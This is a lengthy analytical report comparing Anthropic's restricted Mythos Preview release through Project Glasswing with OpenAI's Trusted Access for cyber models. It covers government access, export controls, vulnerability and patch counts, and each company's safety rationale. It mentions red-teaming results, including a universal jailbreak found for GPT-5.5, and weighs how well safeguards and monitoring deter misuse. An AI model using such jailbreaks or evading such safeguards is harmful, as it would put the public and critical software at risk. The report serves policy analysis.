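Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos Preview before it announced the model, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*. On April 14 the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments to say it was setting up protections so that agencies could begin using a version of Mythos. The office gave no date and did not promise access to every department. The Treasury was already seeking the model to look for flaws in its own software.

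The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, was among the first agencies to get access. Two sources told Axios that it was already using Mythos Preview (*Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026), although the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's proposed limits on military use of its models. In March, Anthropic had won a court order that blocked a ban on government use.

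Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency that helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, still had no access on April 21. This was awkward because the programme was meant to protect critical infrastructure. CISA had Mythos Preview by mid-June, according to Defense One (2026). In July, Stanciuc's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the agency was using Mythos to look for bugs in government software.

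In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. The objections concerned security and computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and worried that new members would leave too little for government users.

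Anthropic disputed the second objection. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson said that computing power was not a constraint and that the company was discussing additional members with the government. A month later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in the plan the White House had opposed. It credited several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

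The government evidently had a say in the expansion, but Anthropic did not state that officials had approved the new members, or whether the original 70 were among them. The objections most likely delayed the expansion by a few weeks without making it smaller. The White House may also have won changes to the list that neither side has made public.

The government gained much more control on June 12, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used an "is-informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a licence for something that others may do without one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. In three earlier opinions, the department had advised that using software through the cloud was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees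 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The order did not apply to Mythos Preview, and some early members kept using it. Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. However, the government now had to approve the organisations that got access to Mythos 5. Its letter of June 26 also allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved partners to use the model.

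When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other American and international members. The government had objected to an expansion in April, but now it was helping decide, member by member, who could use the newest model, which made Glasswing less of a private programme than it had been at launch.

OpenAI also came under pressure, and on June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, but in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. In either case, OpenAI's promise to admit defenders by objective criteria did not fully describe how it released the model.

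Some government bodies received models to test rather than to defend government systems. In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to Britain's AISI and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI later tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and it also tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic promised in June to give US government testers earlier access to its most capable models.

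### Britain and OpenAI's agreements abroad

Britain had early access to both companies' models through AISI, which later tested Mythos 5 as well. But AISI did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to a person quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (September 2026).

On June 22, OpenAI announced that over the previous month it had set up Trusted Access partnerships with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions such as ENISA. It described its work with Britain separately, as a growing partnership on security and testing.

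The announcement did not specify which agencies or models each agreement covered. Trusted Access normally meant GPT-5.5 with looser filters, which was easier to share than Mythos Preview because the public could already buy the underlying model. OpenAI was willing to work with many governments, but those governments may not have received a model as powerful as the one Glasswing's members had.

### The European Union's wait for Mythos

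In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the European Commission to offer access and began contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The week before, Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice.

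In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission asking for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco late that month to request the model.

Anthropic agreed in principle within days. It told the Commission over the weekend before June 1 that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described this as an offer, with the two sides still discussing how ENISA could use the model securely, although some reports implied that access was immediate. One question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when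 European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

The US order of June 12 interrupted these talks. By June 19 ENISA had learned that it would not get access after all. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep using Mythos Preview. Giving a foreign agency new access during a dispute over foreign access may have seemed too risky.

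ENISA had access by September 10, when Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5. This was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than three months after its offer. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on September 3.

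GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairer comparison because OpenAI restricted that model too. OpenAI introduced it on August 10, and ENISA already had it by the September announcement, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). So OpenAI took at most a month to share a restricted model with the EU, still much faster than Anthropic.

The US government was responsible for only part of the delay. Its controls were in force for 18 of the 156 days between April 7 and September 10. More than seven weeks passed before Anthropic made its offer, and another ten weeks passed after the controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government during those ten weeks, so it is unclear how much of that time was the company's choice.

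The EU's obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. This pressure may have helped bring about the September agreement, but the Commission has not said whether it did. The agreement did not include Mythos 5.1, which left the EU a version behind.

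## What each programme found and fixed

Anthropic announced in May that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A month later OpenAI announced that more than 500,000 findings from Codex Security, Daybreak's code scanner, had been fixed. These totals can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counted only flaws of high or critical severity, while OpenAI gave no severity and relied on software to judge which findings were fixed. Some of the companies' smaller totals are easier to compare, and they suggest that both programmes found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

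### Flaws in the partners' own software

Anthropic reported on May 22 that, after one month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, an average of about 200 each. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

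Anthropic did not list the partners' flaws or say how many they had fixed. Each partner presumably rated severity by its own rules. The total is plausible, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, but outsiders cannot check it.

Partners appeared to be fixing flaws as well as finding them. A new release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These gains cannot all be credited to Glasswing, however. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks was also using OpenAI's models, and reported that the models together did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

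### The open-source scan

Anthropic published far more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the results as of May 22. The last two rows are a separate count, because Anthropic also reported some flaws that nobody had checked.

| Stage | Flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
| High or critical, according to the model | 6,202 | 26.9% of suspected flaws |
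| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28.2% of those the model rated high or critical |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |

Anthropic calls the 23,019 suspected flaws "candidates", meaning every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced, before anyone reviewed it. Six outside security firms did most of the checking. About nine in ten of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious were real, but only about six in ten were serious.

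Anthropic applied that second rate, 62.4%, to all 6,202 suspected serious flaws and projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these, so more than two thirds were still unconfirmed.

The projection would be too high if the firms had started with the most convincing reports. It could be too low because it leaves out every flaw the model rated medium or low. On a later set of findings, the firms raised 35 of the model's 404 medium ratings to high or critical. The estimate seems reasonable, but it is a forecast of what reviewers would confirm.

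Maintainers often rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. Patrick Garrity (2026) compared their ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck. Among the flaws for which both ratings were public in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their code, so they may consider a flaw minor even if it looks alarming in isolation. If their ratings are more accurate, 1,094 is too high as well.

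One of the serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a free library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look legitimate. The maintainers patched the flaw before Anthropic described it.

### Why patches came slowly

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws. It sent 175 of these without checking them, because some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

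Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75. Many were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows, so it expected many more patches soon. It had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. Maintainers also already had more security work than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first reason, the 90-day deadline, explains only a small part of the shortfall, and overload probably explains much more of it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97. The 90 days for all of those flaws ended by August 20. On November 2, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 629 patches in total. Even if all of them fixed flaws from the May group, about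 60% of that group was still unpatched as far as Anthropic knew, though it may have later discarded some of those reports as duplicates.

Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it does not show the typical wait after a flaw is reported.

Many open-source projects have very few people to do this work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. In the photo example, three volunteers could probably fix one missing size check in a few weeks, but not fifty such flaws at once.

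The dashboard also shows a bottleneck at an earlier stage, before maintainers hear of a flaw.

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's models found about 91 suspected flaws a day, while Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic attributes the delay in reporting the rest to limited capacity.

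In October Anthropic tried to speed up reporting with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. They judged 85 good enough to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. An OpenSSL engineer said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

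curl had a worse experience, accepting only five of 45 reports as vulnerabilities. But Anthropic's own analysis had rated 44 of those 45 as low severity, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's founder, so the two results do not contradict each other. The service saves Anthropic the work of checking and gives that work to maintainers. Anthropic therefore recommends it only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

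### Disputes over Anthropic's data

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. In their place, its public ledger lists a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a string of characters computed from the finding's description, so once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. The hash cannot show that the flaw is real or serious. Until the description is published, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and the firms it pays for that judgment.

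Garrity at VulnCheck checked the ledger several times and found that it listed fewer fixed flaws than the dashboard. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 27 in the ledger in June, while the dashboard had listed 97 in May. The gap had widened by September, when the ledger had 202 and the dashboard 421, and again by November, when the ledger had 217 and the dashboard 629.

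VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called it a "staggering failure" that the ledger showed only 217 fixes for 37,966 suspected flaws. It also noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws but only 15 fixes since September. The dashboard shows 208 more fixes over the same period. Timing may explain part of the mismatch, since Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and reveals which project a flaw affects only after its disclosure window closes. This is a guess, and Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) appeared. The criticism of the record-keeping is fair, but the true number of fixes since September is probably much higher than 15.

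VulnCheck also counted about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger, and questioned how Anthropic could still claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were real. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that it listed twice itself, and marks an entry as withdrawn if someone else already knew about the flaw. Garrity instead took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

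The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic, which discovered that it had reported many flaws to maintainers more than once. Several of its totals fell between October and November when it stopped counting the repeats. Each repeat presumably took up some of an overworked maintainer's time. The 94.2% figure also means less than it seems to, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it was already known or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic itself says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact.

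Finally, VulnCheck questioned how dangerous the flaws were. It traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. That share probably leaves out many flaws that partners found in their own products and announced under their own names. The low exploitation is hard to interpret, because it would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. Still, it is evidence against the idea that every serious rating pointed to an imminent attack.

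### What OpenAI counted

On April 14, OpenAI said Codex Security had "contributed to" fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities since its launch in March. That could include fixes for which people did most of the work. OpenAI did not say who rated the flaws or confirmed the fixes.

OpenAI also reported more serious findings than fixes. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* quotes the company's figures from a 30-day test that ended before the March launch. Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a program's code) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Together, these are nearly four times the number of serious fixes OpenAI claimed in April. The two figures can't be used to calculate a repair rate because they cover different periods and probably different users, and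 some of the findings may have been false alarms.

By June 22, Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. A graphic in the announcement of these figures showed only the larger count of fixed findings, labelled "Fixed findings".

The 70,000 figure is better evidence of repairs because a person decided in each case that the problem was gone. OpenAI did not explain how its software decides this. A finding might disappear because a programmer fixed the flaw or because someone deleted or rewrote that code for another reason. OpenAI also did not break down either number by severity, so the increase from 3,000 in April to 70,000 in June combines growth in use with a switch from counting serious flaws to counting findings of every kind.

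The main totals differ in almost every respect that matters for a ranking.

| Total | Severity | Verification | Whose code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's partners: over 10,000 found | High or critical | No common method published | The partners' own |
| Anthropic's scan: 23,019 suspected | Any | People had checked only a small share | Open-source projects |
| Codex Security, April: over 3,000 fixed | High or critical | Not described | Users' code, including open-source projects |
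| Codex Security, June: over 70,000 fixed | Not given | People marked them as fixed | Users' code, including open-source projects |
| Codex Security, June: over 500,000 fixed | Not given | Software judged them fixed | Users' code, including open-source projects |

Suppose both programmes had handled the volunteers' missing size check. Anthropic would count it as a suspected flaw on the day the model flagged it, and as patched only after the volunteers released their repair on April 20. OpenAI could count it as fixed once Codex Security no longer detected the problem. On April 21 both companies would report a success, although most of the websites would still be running the old code.

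### Closer comparisons

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Codex Security is Claude Security. In the first three weeks of its public beta, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day. The 70,000 fixes in Codex Security average roughly 650 a day. But Claude Security was new and open only to Enterprise customers, and neither company gave the severity of the flaws, so the difference probably reflects the number of users more than the quality of the tools.

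According to Anthropic's figures, by late May customers using Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, had patched over twenty times as many flaws as maintainers had from the open-source scan. Anthropic explains that companies were fixing their own code, whereas the scan depended on volunteers and private disclosure. That explanation seems right, and it suggests that the number of repairs depends less on how powerful the model is than on whether the person who receives the report can change the code.

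Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme of paid researchers, is the closest match to Anthropic's scan for open-source software. OpenAI's latest figures for the programme date from after the company's September offer of $1 billion in support.

| | Anthropic's scan, November 2 | Patch the Planet, latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 | 65 |
| Flaws | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 1,885 findings |
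| Repairs | 629 flaws patched | 458 patches accepted by maintainers |
| Repairs per 100 flaws | 12 | 24 |
| Repairs per project | 0.9 | 7 |

Patch the Planet reached far fewer projects but got about twice as many repairs per flaw found. The most likely reason is its paid researchers, who had written and tested 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted about 70% of them. A maintainer can review a finished patch more quickly than write one. Anthropic sometimes suggests patches too, but sending reports to hundreds of projects leaves more of the work to volunteers.

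This comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI counts a patch once a maintainer accepts it, while Anthropic waits for a release. One patch may repair several flaws, and OpenAI does not say how serious its findings were. The totals for the first week of Patch the Planet vary greatly with what is counted. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reported 51 security issues in 19 projects, with 19 of the issues already fixed, alongside hundreds of ordinary bugs. For the same week, OpenAI reported hundreds of issues and dozens of accepted patches.

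Counts also give a trivial flaw the same weight as a dangerous one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a critical flaw in PHP, a language used by a large share of the world's websites. The research firm Calif found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz found it independently. Over two months, PHP's maintainers prepared the fix while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the announcement. This one finding may have mattered more than hundreds of others in the count, but because Wiz found it too, it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from OpenAI's programme.

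### Announcements from 21 organisations

Independently of Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals, Epoch AI counted the flaws announced by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview on their software. High- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The May figure may have risen since, because public records often appear some time after a discovery.

These announcements are more useful than a list of suspected flaws because large software makers usually announce a flaw when they have a repair ready. The increase in announcements is therefore probably also an increase in fixes. This fits with the extra patches from Palo Alto Networks and Oracle, and with the idea that organisations can act faster on their own code than volunteers can on outside reports.

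The timing suggests that Mythos Preview helped, but Epoch AI did not attribute the whole increase to it. Anthropic's free credits may explain part of the rise. If a company had previously paid to examine a tenth of its software each month and free credits let it examine half, it would find about five times as many flaws with the same model, assuming the flaws were spread evenly through its code.

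This explanation is more credible because older models could also find many flaws. The count of announcements has no comparison group, and organisations that joined Glasswing may also have assigned more engineers to security that spring. Daybreak began in May, when some of Anthropic's partners were using both companies' models, so OpenAI's support may account for some of that month's announcements. It can hardly explain the whole increase, since announcements had already more than doubled in April.

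## How each company justified its policy, and who was alarmed

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected models with strong hacking skills to become common soon, and both wanted defenders to prepare. They disagreed mainly about safeguards, which OpenAI, but not Anthropic, considered good enough for a wide release in April. Financial officials in several countries reacted far more strongly to Anthropic's warning than to anything OpenAI released that spring, although many of them had not yet been able to test Mythos Preview.

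### Anthropic's case for a head start

Anthropic's announcements of April 7 and June 2 contain an argument with roughly this structure:

1. Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.
2. No company yet has safeguards that would reliably stop criminals from misusing such a model.
3. Other companies will soon have similar models, and some may release them carelessly.
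4. If defenders repair a flaw before then, attackers can no longer use it.
5. Therefore Anthropic should withhold the model from the public and give the makers of critical software a head start.

The plan depends on the fourth premise, which is mostly unstated. The premise is true of any single flaw once users install the patch. But a head start helps much less if repairs fall behind, as they did in open-source software, though Glasswing's corporate members probably benefited more from the same weeks.

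In its launch statement, Anthropic called Mythos's hacking skills a "leap". But nine days later, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the model was not qualitatively different from earlier ones (Fischer, 2026, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s New AI Model?*). He described it as the culmination of a trend in which models improve at everything, and as the first to show elite hacking skills.

The two descriptions are compatible if the danger has a threshold. A model that can complete nine of an attack's ten steps is of little use to an amateur, but a slightly better model that completes all ten could be very useful. Anthropic's argument only requires that Mythos Preview had crossed such a threshold, not that it broke with the trend. By June, Anthropic itself wrote that the model continued a long-term trend. "Leap" was still a fair word for exploit development, where Epoch AI estimated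 that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend.

### OpenAI's case for verified access

OpenAI set out its reasoning when it started Trusted Access in February and again when it expanded the scheme on April 14. It amounts to this:

1. Defenders and attackers often make the same request, so the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.
2. Checks on identity and use can be largely automatic, so a company can approve thousands of defenders.
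3. Attackers already use AI, and better tools and more computing time make even existing models more dangerous, so defenders need help now.
4. Current safeguards reduce the risk enough for OpenAI to release its current models widely.
5. Therefore OpenAI should sell its models to the public with safeguards, relax those safeguards for verified defenders, and keep tighter limits on its most permissive models.

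OpenAI's third premise is close to Anthropic's. In February, OpenAI predicted that many companies would soon offer models with hacking skills, including open-weight models. Anthropic concluded that a few important defenders should get a head start before that happened, while OpenAI concluded that as many defenders as possible should start using such models at once.

OpenAI also rejected the idea of waiting for a threshold. It pointed out in April that people were getting more out of existing models by surrounding them with better software and letting them run for longer. On this view, danger increases gradually, and a company should tighten its safeguards at the same pace. OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment": releasing a model carefully, watching how people use it and adjusting the rules. Anthropic did something similar, but with a weaker model, when it tried its new filters on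 Opus 4.7.

The main disagreement is between Anthropic's second premise and OpenAI's fourth. On April 14, OpenAI wrote that versions of its current safeguards should be enough for more powerful future models, and it released GPT-5.5 nine days later. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model with Mythos-level hacking abilities to the general public. These statements do not quite contradict each other, because Anthropic was writing about stronger models than GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was only a few months behind those models, and a safeguard that failed on one would probably fail on the other.

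The evidence from that spring favours Anthropic's premise, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But AISI also made progress towards one for Fable 5, which Anthropic released a week after its June statement. By mid-June both companies were selling very capable models behind safeguards they knew were imperfect.

### The objection from GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reported in June that some sceptics argued Anthropic must have exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and caused no catastrophe.

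The first half of this objection is partly right, since Mythos Preview was better at developing exploits overall, but not at every kind. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* points out that on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 wrote working exploits for 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 12 for Mythos Preview. Including successes through an unintended route also narrows Mythos Preview's overall lead on that test, to 226 against 210. OpenAI was therefore selling much of the ability that Anthropic was withholding, though with filters.

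The second half is much weaker. Even if the release of GPT-5.5 had created an alarming ten percent chance per year of a disastrous attack, the chance of seeing one in the seven weeks before Epoch AI wrote would have been only about 1.4 percent. Seven weeks without one were therefore likely whether or not Anthropic was right. GPT-5.5's safeguards may also have prevented some attacks, in which case their absence is weak evidence of what an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have done.

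Anthropic had predicted that rivals would catch up quickly, and OpenAI came close within weeks with GPT-5.5. This weakened Anthropic's case for caution, because it limited the benefit to the abilities in which Mythos Preview still led.

Even a lead of a few months can matter a great deal when companies are repairing operating systems and browsers. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to Mythos-level abilities would probably have forced defenders to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Soon after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #2* that every alternative to the limited release was vastly worse. He wrote this before GPT-5.5 came out, when Anthropic had a stronger case than it did by May.

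### Defenders without access

OpenAI's most effective criticism was about the defenders Anthropic had not chosen. On April 14, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios. Technology leaders also warned in American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* that limits on the best security tools could give attackers an early advantage.

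This warning is right only under certain conditions. If no attacker has a model like Mythos Preview, a small bank outside Glasswing is no worse off because JPMorganChase has one. It may benefit, since the large bank's suppliers will fix software that both banks use. The small bank suffers if attackers get a comparable model first, or if it is slow to install patches. Because of the patch gap, a large number of patches from Glasswing's members could briefly increase the danger to everyone who updates late.

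Banks also have software of their own that no Glasswing member will repair. By mid-April Morgan Stanley and BNY were testing Mythos Preview, but senior executives at a large bank and a financial infrastructure company in Europe had not been able to, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). British banks were still waiting on May 29. In Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but this had become caught up in a process with the US administration. Anthropic was therefore not solely responsible for which banks had to wait.

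Anthropic conceded much of the general criticism. In June it acknowledged that far more defenders than it could hand-pick would need the most advanced tools, and said it wanted to provide wide access once that was safe. In April it had also suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be the best place for large security projects. Such a body would address the complaint that a single company was choosing whom to protect, but in October Anthropic was still making the choices itself, with the US government involved in some of them.

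### Publicity as a motive

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of using fear to sell Claude Mythos. On the podcast Core Memory, he compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and is about to drop it, then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million to customers of his choosing. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays a Business Insider report, Altman accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate but thought fear would be a very effective justification for people who wanted to keep AI in a few hands.

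The joke is wrong about the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement, which was credit that Anthropic gave to defenders, not a price they had to pay. Altman's wider suspicion has more force, because Anthropic gained from the attention. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported on April 15 that investors were offering to value the company at $800 billion, more than double its value two months earlier. By June 11, Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion.

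How much Mythos contributed to this is unclear. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That quarter ended a week before the launch, so investors had another good reason to pay more.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, renewed the accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. He wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", first by calling a model too dangerous and then by selling one like it with some guardrails added. He traced the routine to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator, GPT-2. Several people behind that decision, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic.

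The parallel with GPT-2 is a fair reason for suspicion, since the same people had raised an alarm before, but the evidence for the two warnings was different. In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive text. In 2026, Anthropic could point to working exploits and to flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. Outside testers later found that Mythos Preview could take over a browser engine and that other models could not.

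Amodei replied that caution had cost Anthropic money. He said this in the interview that 虎嗅网 summarised, and in more detail in October, when Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, accused the company of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), the model was ready in February, but Anthropic did not let the public use a model of this class until its safeguards were ready in June.

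Four months probably overstates the delay. Companies normally test a model between training and release, so Anthropic would have needed part of February and March anyway. Measured from the April announcement to the release of Fable 5, the delay was about two months. But the public version still had filters on most security work, so the delay was much longer than four months for customers who wanted those abilities.

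Going two to four months without public sales is costly in an industry where rivals release models every few weeks. Anthropic may still have wanted publicity, since a company might accept lost sales in exchange for fame and a higher valuation. But a warning can be true even if the company profits from it, and Kaplan's calm description of the model fits poorly with a campaign to frighten people. Most plausibly, Anthropic believed its warning and was happy to have the attention.

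### Computing power and government pressure as motives

Some also suggest that Anthropic could not have offered Mythos Preview to the public even if it had wanted to. The model was expensive, and in April the White House reportedly objected to expanding Glasswing, partly on the grounds that Anthropic had too little computing power.

Anthropic denied this, and its expansion of Glasswing in June is good evidence that it had enough capacity for a larger programme. But it may still have been unable to serve the public in April, since millions of customers would use far more computing power than 200 organisations. The June price cut is also consistent with the suggestion, because it may mean that the newer model was cheaper to run or that Anthropic had obtained more chips.

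Still, a company short of chips can ration a model with high prices and usage limits, as AI companies often do. It doesn't need to announce that the model is dangerous, and doing so invites regulators to intervene. Scarce computing power may have made the decision easier for Anthropic, but there is little public evidence that it drove the decision.

The US government may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News on April 10 that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). Anthropic's launch statement mentions discussions with officials but no such agreement, and presents the restriction as the company's own decision.

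Anthropic briefed senior officials before the launch, so both accounts could be partly true. If there was a firm agreement, it did not stop the government from putting Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release, which suggests that officials had not figured everything out by then.

### What identity checks can do

The second premise is the weakest part of OpenAI's argument. A passport identifies a person but doesn't show what they plan to do. A security researcher with a clean record may sell exploits to criminals, and government hackers have genuine passports. Criminals can also take over an honest researcher's account.

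Identity checks are still useful because a user who has given a real name risks a ban or prosecution, and cannot easily open new accounts after losing one. But the checks deter misuse only if the company can see what users do. OpenAI acknowledged this in April, when it warned that it might limit access to permissive models for customers who do not let it retain their data or who reach the models through another company's platform. In those cases, OpenAI may know little about the user or the purpose of a request. Verification therefore depends on monitoring, which OpenAI's slogan about letting defenders in on the basis of objective criteria omits.

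Checks on users also do little to stop an attacker who has a working jailbreak, because that attacker never applies for trusted access. OpenAI's best reply is that it uses several layers of protection and does not expect any one of them to stop everyone. That is a reasonable answer to the threat from criminals of ordinary skill, but it is less reassuring about well-funded groups, the attackers who worried many governments most.

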